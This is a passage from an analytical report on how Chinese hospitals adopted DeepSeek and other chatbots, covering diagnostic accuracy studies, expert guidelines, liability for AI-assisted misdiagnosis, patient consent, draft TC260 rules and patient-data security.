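| DeepSeek alone | 172 | 86% |

DeepSeek's score is higher here than in the ten-hospital study partly because only the main diagnosis had to match. The gap between the last two rows means that in at least 14 cases the model was right and the intern who had read its answer was still wrong. In those cases the interns relied on the model too little, but the totals do not show how often an intern dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

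Interns with DeepSeek took 7.0 minutes per patient and interns alone took 11.3, which is puzzling because the assisted interns were supposed to reach their own diagnosis first, and that should have made them slower. It is also unclear which model the study tested. Huang and colleagues write that they used R1 with the "deep-think" feature off, but in DeepSeek's public app at the time, users switched R1 on by turning that feature on. If the researchers used the app, they may have tested V3.

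*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) also found a benefit for less experienced doctors. Seven junior doctors wrote diagnostic reports before and after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions. Five senior experts, who did not know which reports were which, scored the later ones higher. The doctors saw the same cases twice, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

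All of this work used written cases rather than live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is a rare randomized trial with real patients. It tested a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment, much like the "pre-consultation" systems in Chinese hospitals. The 2,069 patients either used the chatbot or went straight to the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not, and the patients who used it found communication easier. The trial's main measures did not include whether patients got the right diagnosis or recovered sooner.

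### The wider research and newer models

Research on DeepSeek has grown quickly, but most of it is weak. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (2026) reviewed 353 studies published between January and November 2025 and rated 66.6% of them low quality and 6.8% high quality. Many of the studies used exam questions or invented cases. Few trials, if any, measured patient outcomes.

DeepSeek did better in 126 of the 283 studies that compared it with other models, a competitor did better in 73, and there was no clear winner in 84. Results varied a lot by task. In one of the better studies, V3 matched senior radiologists at diagnosing liver cancer from imaging findings. In another, R1 correctly diagnosed only 65% of corneal diseases, compared with 92.5% for specialists. R1 also triaged only 48.4% of non-critical emergency patients correctly.

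A system that checks nursing records on a hospital's own servers had one of the more encouraging results. The share of records with omissions fell from 7.19% to 1.79%. The system probably worked because the task is narrow and a nurse can easily see whether the software is right.

Nearly all these results are for R1 and V3 as they were in 2025, and 61 of the 353 studies did not state which version they tested. *ClinicalMC* (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on decisions over the course of a patient's treatment. Three experienced doctors gave its standard version 9.00 out of 10 on English cases and 8.75 on Chinese ones, but gave the reasoning version only 7.60 on the English cases. These scores are doctors' ratings, so they are not directly comparable with R1's 64%.

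Newer models are probably more accurate than R1, but a hospital that runs a model on its own servers keeps the old version until its staff replace it. Some hospitals also installed smaller, weaker versions. The models that hospitals have since built themselves each need their own test, because R1's results are a poor guide to their accuracy.

### The case for going ahead

Hospital leaders had serious reasons not to wait for better studies. Gao and Sun interviewed several of them at the annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body in March 2025. Liu Lianxin, the Communist Party secretary of a large hospital in Anhui province that had already installed DeepSeek, wanted to pool the country's medical data and use AI to share the best treatment methods with remote hospitals. Yang Jiefu, a heart specialist in Beijing, pointed out that many people with chronic diseases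 do not know they are ill or do not get treatment. He thought AI could help local clinics screen patients and send the results to senior doctors, but said it still lacked experience with complicated cases.

Liu Zhongjun, an orthopaedic surgeon at Peking University Third Hospital, was trying out language models on difficult cases with his team. He saw great potential but wanted thorough testing before anyone used them on patients. He said that even one error in 10,000 would be too much for the patient it happened to. No doctor meets that standard, so a fairer test is whether patients would do better with the model than with the care they get now.

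In some places that care is poor. The Wire China cites a study in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians correctly diagnosed unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. In another study, Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, diagnosed angina and asthma correctly 77% of the time, compared with 25% for doctors in a small city in Henan province. But it ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable medicines at high rates.

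The argument for moving quickly is therefore strongest for village clinics and small towns. It is much weaker for the top 100 hospitals, which have some of the country's best specialists and could have tested the tools first.

### The profession's own guidelines

Doctors and lawyers had tried to set a standard a month before the *JAMA* commentary appeared. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines, *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions*, for a committee of the Beijing Health Law Society and a legal and ethics group of the Chinese Society of Biomedical Engineering. The 22 experts who discussed the text came mostly from large hospitals, but three worked for companies: a medical imaging firm, JD Health's internet hospital and the computer maker Lenovo. Such companies could gain from wider adoption, although the guidelines call for a good deal of work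 by hospitals before they deploy DeepSeek.

The consensus calls for three assessments before deployment:

- **Medical need:** which departments would use the model and for what, and whether the hospital's data are good enough.
- **Technical capacity:** whether the hospital has the staff, servers and network to run it.
- **Law and ethics:** whether the hospital handles patients' data lawfully, and whether the model could treat some groups of patients unfairly.

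None of these is a test of accuracy. The hospital should test that later, during installation, by trying the model on many real cases covering different illnesses and age groups. It should use the model with patients only if the model meets targets set in advance. Staff must pass an exam before they use the model, and a qualified professional must confirm its output. Once the model is in use, the hospital should keep comparing its diagnoses with reliable ones, such as pathology results.

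This advice is sensible, and following it would have prevented much of the uncertainty about the top 100 hospitals. But the consensus sets no minimum number of cases or passing score, so a hospital could test a model on 21 cases and claim to have complied. It also describes DeepSeek as able to spot tumours and fractures in X-rays and scans, although V3 and R1 could process only text at the time.

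Li (2025), a member of the drafting group who heads a medical data centre at a Beijing hospital, presented the consensus as a standard path that would help hospitals avoid detours. The consensus came out on 29 March 2025, after most of the deployments covered by the review of the top 100 hospitals. It has no legal force, because professional societies cannot order hospitals to test anything. The official testing system promised in the 2025 Opinions could require testing if it becomes a rule.

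## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis and for patient data

When a doctor in a Chinese hospital makes a harmful mistake while using AI, the patient normally claims against the hospital. The hospital can then try to recover money from the doctor or the software's supplier. China has no liability rule written for AI in diagnosis, so lawyers rely on the Civil Code's ordinary law on medical injuries. No Chinese court is known to have applied that law to a hospital chatbot. The legal duties for handling patient data are more specific and still apply when a hospital runs DeepSeek on its own servers.

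### Why the hospital is likelier to pay than DeepSeek

Wang and Zhou, who work at two law schools in Hunan, argue as follows:

1. AI may only assist. A qualified doctor has to make the final diagnosis.
2. The doctor is therefore responsible for accepting or rejecting what the model suggests.
3. A court should judge that choice by what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same situation.
4. If a hospital has installed DeepSeek on its own servers and a misdiagnosis follows, a court is more likely to find fault with the treatment than a defect in a product.

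The Civil Code treats these two kinds of claim differently:

| | Treatment liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient must prove | A fault by the hospital or its staff caused the injury | A defect in the product caused the injury |
| Is a careful defendant safe? | Generally yes | No, the maker is liable even without fault |
| Whom the patient can claim from | The hospital | The maker, the seller or the hospital |

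Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation, judges deciding what a reasonable doctor would have done consider how urgent the case was, the local level of medicine and the qualifications of the staff. A village doctor handling an emergency at night therefore does not have to match a Beijing specialist.

A product liability claim against DeepSeek would be difficult because the company released a general model, not a medical one. If the hospital added a knowledge base or trained the model further, the patient would also struggle to show that the mistake came from DeepSeek's version. Device law may not help either. Under the device regulator's 2021 principles, software counts as a device if it interprets scans or heart tracings for a medical purpose, but not if it handles only patients' complaints and written report conclusions. A contractor that sells a finished diagnostic assistant built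 on DeepSeek is more exposed to liability because it chose the medical purpose.

Even against such a contractor, the patient would have to prove a defect. Wang and Zhou propose asking whether the software performed as well as a "rational algorithm" should. They admit that this standard is hard to define, and instead ask whether the developer took proper care and followed the rules. But that approach reintroduces fault into a form of liability that is not supposed to require it. It also gives judges little guidance while China has no official test for medical language models.

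Suppliers have an interest in the rule that AI only assists. In *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（下）* (杨, 2026), JD Health, an online health company, says that a doctor who relies on wrong information from its AI is responsible for the result. The company accepts responsibility for obvious errors in basic consultations, within the terms of its agreement.

### When the doctor follows a wrong suggestion

If a doctor accepted DeepSeek's wrong answer about the two-year-old who had inhaled an object, and the delay harmed the child, the doctor would be at fault because a reasonable doctor would have listened to the child's chest. The hospital would have to pay compensation, and could recover the money from the doctor only if the doctor had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Wang and Zhou would count it as gross negligence if a doctor failed to question advice that clearly contradicts medical knowledge.

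Liability is harder to assign when a careful doctor would also have missed the model's mistake. If the model overlooks a rare interaction between two drugs, and the doctor's usual reference books don't mention it, the doctor has done nothing wrong. The patient may get no compensation unless they can prove a defect in the software.

The patient's lawyer could still argue that the hospital should have tested the model before installing it, and Wang and Zhou accept that failing to do so could count as fault. Even the top 100 hospitals published no evidence of such testing for most of their deployments. Changing the burden of proof could also help the patient. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, a paper on diagnostic software for children, proposes a heavier burden for developers when a child under three suffers severe and permanent harm.

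Zhang Peng, vice-president of Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou, told Yang that hidden errors and excessive reliance on AI remain a legal grey area. After an accident, it may be unclear whether the software failed, the doctor neglected to check it or the hospital designed the workflow badly. All three may be true, in which case a court would have to divide the liability.

### When the doctor rejects a right one

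Doctors also ignore good advice, as some of the interns in the Guangzhou study did. Wang and Zhou think a doctor who does so is not negligent if a considerable number of respected colleagues would have supported the choice, even if the model turns out to have been right. But they also think a doctor may be at fault for keeping to a traditional treatment for the sake of absolute safety when the model suggested a new one. These two positions are hard to reconcile, since respected colleagues often prefer the traditional treatment too.

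The standard could also become stricter over time. Under the Civil Code, a doctor's care must match the level of medicine at the time of treatment. If most doctors start checking difficult cases with a model, a doctor who never does may look careless. A patient's lawyer could find in saved logs every correct suggestion the doctor dismissed, so some doctors might follow the model to protect themselves. A short note explaining why they disagreed would protect them better. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, told Yicai in October 2026 that courts would look closely at whether the hospital had kept complete treatment records.

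Some patients have started to gather their own evidence by uploading their records to DeepSeek and asking whether the hospital was at fault. Wang and Zhou want the law to specify that such answers alone cannot prove a medical error. That seems right, because the chatbot has not examined the patient and may lack information about why the doctor avoided a particular drug.

### Does the patient have to know?

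Doctors in China must explain a patient's condition and treatment to the patient, and they need specific consent for surgery and special examinations or treatments. If they fail to inform the patient and this harms the patient, the hospital is liable.

It is not clear that doctors need a patient's specific consent to ask a chatbot about a diagnosis. Wang and Zhou still want doctors to disclose how they use AI, arguing that patients need to know about anything that carries significant risks or benefits for them. In the closest case they discuss, a court found that a hospital had violated the right to know by using a surgical robot to place electrodes in a patient's skull without telling the guardian. That ruling is weak support for a duty to disclose chatbot use, because the robot was part of an invasive procedure with its own risks. For online care, Article 9 of the 2022 Rules requires hospitals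 to explain the risks and obtain consent before treatment, but it does not mention AI.

A dispute in Xuzhou, Jiangsu province, shows why patients care who is responsible when a doctor consults a chatbot. On 25 October 2026 a man surnamed Han took his grandmother to a heart clinic for high blood pressure. He told the doctor that she was allergic to a common class of blood pressure drugs and had high uric acid. The doctor offered to look something up, then opened Doubao, a public chatbot, on a phone. Han says he refused a drug that the doctor was about to prescribe after Doubao's answer described it as suitable. The hospital told Huashang Daily that the doctor had checked a new drug, found it unsuitable and prescribed nothing (*网友称医生用豆包开药，医院回应*, 2026). Han's video shows a warning on the phone to use something with caution or avoid it, which fits the hospital's account slightly better, but the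 warning may refer to a different drug.

A commentary in the Xiaoxiang Morning Herald, *医生查豆包不必谈之色变，但需补上规则* (2026), defended the doctor's search as a modern version of checking a drug handbook, but argued that consulting AI without telling patients weakens their right to know. It called for hospital rules on which tools doctors may use, what they must recheck and when they should tell the patient. Such rules would have helped in Xuzhou, where a one-sentence explanation might have prevented the argument.

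### The lawsuit that never happened

According to Wang and Zhou, a story that spread online in 2025 about China's first lawsuit over an AI misdiagnosis was invented. The story included a date (13 March), a court (the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing) and a claim by the patient's family for 3 million yuan. Wang and Zhou report that another story, about a patient in Shanghai who nearly died after an "AI doctor" wrongly diagnosed pneumonia, was also invented.

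Wang and Zhou found no dispute over harm from medical AI software in the public database of Chinese judgments. They use the invented Beijing case as an example. Its "finding" that doctors spent less than two minutes on average reviewing AI reports is also invented, though a hurried reader could mistake it for evidence.

No real case seems to have come to light in China since. Yicai's October 2026 report named only an American one, in which the parents of a 19-year-old student sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice about drugs. OpenAI denies the allegations. In November, *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (Legal Daily, 2026) reviewed the Chinese debate and still described liability standards as vague, without citing a judgment. Harm to patients may have gone unreported, since hospitals can settle complaints privately and a patient may never learn that the doctor used AI.

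### Whether doctors can check everything

A duty to check AI output protects patients only if doctors have the time and skill to check it. Wang Yue, a professor of medical humanities at Peking University, told China News Service that many hospitals give each patient about five minutes (*医生被豆包们逼得坐不住了？*, 2026). Comparing an AI summary with the original record could easily take two of those minutes.

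AI might free up time for this by drafting notes, but hospitals can also use that time to treat more patients. A doctor testing a system at Beijing's Chuiyangliu Hospital said AI could make it possible to see more people (Wei, 2026, *Medical expert's concern about AI sparks discussion*). Between 2023 and 2025, Hubei province tried a more direct solution by letting hospitals limit selected specialists to about 30 patients per half day, so that each patient got at least six minutes on average.

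Another suggestion, which Legal Daily attributes to the *Study Times*, is to define by law how doctors must check AI output and how much care they must take. That would be fairer to doctors because they would know what the law expected of them, but it would not help much if they lacked time to do the required check during an appointment.

The other difficulty is whether doctors will have the skill to catch AI's mistakes. Zhang Wenhong, an infectious disease specialist at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai, became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic for his blunt public advice. At a forum in Hong Kong on 10 January 2026, he said he refused to bring AI into hospital medical record systems. Zhang uses AI himself and believes he can tell when it is wrong, but he worries that young doctors who start from its answers will never learn to spot its errors.

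Wang Xiaochuan, chief executive of the AI company Baichuan, called this fear unfounded. *Renowned Chinese Doctor's Refusal to Integrate AI Into Medical Record System* (Liu, 2026) reports that he wants AI to check the doctor's reasoning and results. The doctor would learn from the feedback, and the patient would have some protection against a beginner's mistakes. Wang has a commercial interest, but his proposal addresses a real weakness in Zhang's position, since trainees need practice and today's patients should not have to suffer for it.

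The two men disagree less than the headlines suggested. Zhang objects mainly to trainees seeing the AI's answer before forming their own, but software that checks a finished diagnosis still leaves them to think for themselves. In March 2026 Zhang recommended treating AI as a "super assistant" to doctors, according to City News Service's *Doctor Expounds on Principle of AI-Enabled Diagnosis and Risks* (2026). Some evidence supports using AI as a second reader. A hospital in Ningbo told Wei that a tool for detecting pancreatic cancer had reviewed more than 180,000 scans and flagged over 20 cancers that initially went unnoticed. But that tool reads images and is not a chatbot, and the hospital's account doesn't mention false alarms.

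Neither Zhang nor Wang offered evidence on whether young Chinese doctors were losing skills. To find out, a teaching hospital could have some trainees diagnose before seeing the model's answer and others after, then test both groups without AI a year later.

### The June 2026 draft guidelines

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published draft guidelines for AI in healthcare on 11 June 2026. According to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), doctors would still make the decisions and would have to review and confirm AI's diagnostic recommendations and treatment plans. Hospitals would tell patients how far AI was involved in their care, and patients could refuse the use of AI.

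The right to refuse goes well beyond the general duty to inform, and it could be hard to honor in practice. A doctor can easily avoid asking DeepSeek for a diagnosis, but keeping AI out of a patient's care is harder if the hospital's record system uses it to draft every discharge summary.

Comments closed on 24 June, and the guidelines were apparently still not final by late 2026. *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a self-published post on Sina, reported that a TC260 working group voted on 18 July on whether to release technical guidance for six sectors, including health, for public comment. If so, the committee was still working on the subject, possibly in a more formal type of document.

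TC260's draft general guidelines of January 2026, written with help from an NHC statistics centre and companies including Huawei and Ant Group, describe this series as practical guidance, so a hospital that ignored even a final version would not automatically break the law. A judge might still consult it when deciding what a careful hospital should have done.

### What local deployment protects

Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, write in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* that many hospitals see an on-site model as a secure way to protect private data. The argument holds for one risk, that patients' details reach an outside company. Legal Daily warns that careless uploads to outside models can make both hospitals and staff liable. It adds that many hospitals have no rules separating medical systems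 from public chatbots. A local model gives little protection if doctors find it slow and use public chatbots on their phones instead.

Local deployment also doesn't protect patient data from people who already have access. A contractor may keep a remote connection for maintenance, and an employee may look up a neighbour's illness. A chatbot that can search all the hospital's records could make snooping easier, because one question might replace hours of opening files. If the model runs on a private cloud, the hospital also has to trust whoever operates the machines.

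Badly configured servers are another danger. In March 2025 China's national network and information security notification centre warned about Ollama, a free program that many people use to run DeepSeek on their own machines. By default Ollama did not require a login, so anyone who could reach an exposed server could use the model, and might be able to extract data or delete model files. The centre advised users to restrict network access and require authentication. The warning was not specific to hospitals. A server without an internet connection is much safer, but if it is unprotected, anyone on the hospital's internal network could still get into it.

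Training creates a different problem, because a model can sometimes repeat text it learned from. Wang and Zhou recommend removing identifying details from old cases before training, so that at least five people match any remaining description. Someone who knows a patient's age, sex and district would then have at most a one-in-five chance of picking out the patient's record. But if all five have HIV, that person still learns the diagnosis. Rare diseases and detailed notes also make it hard to find five similar patients.

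### What the law requires for patient data

The National Health Commission set three relevant duties in the 2022 Rules, all limited to online care:

- **Article 27:** hospitals must have systems for network security, data security and privacy, and sign agreements with partners that set out each side's responsibilities.
- **Article 28:** after a leak of personal information or medical data, hospitals must promptly notify the authorities and act to contain it.
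- **Article 33:** online care platforms must meet at least level three of China's five-level security protection scheme, and upload the test results to the provincial supervision platform.

For systems used on the wards, the relevant rules are the cybersecurity measures that the NHC and two other authorities issued for medical institutions in August 2022. These require hospitals to assess the security risks of new technologies, including AI, before using them. A hospital installing DeepSeek in 2025 therefore had to assess its security, but no national rule required the hospital to test the model's diagnoses. In 2026 the NHC led work on further rules on data security and personal information.

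The Personal Information Protection Law, which applies both online and on hospital wards, classes health information as sensitive and sets stricter conditions for handling it. According to Wang and Zhou, these include individual consent and an explanation of why the hospital needs the data and how its use affects the patient. The conditions matter most when a hospital reuses records to train a model, because a patient who gave a medical history for treatment has not obviously agreed to that. The rules on medical records allow disclosure for care, teaching and research, but training a hospital's own chatbot might not count as any of these.

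The 2025 Opinions promised a "negative list", a Chinese regulatory term for a list of what is prohibited. The list would be most useful if it settled specific questions, such as whether a contractor may keep a model it has trained on a hospital's patient data.
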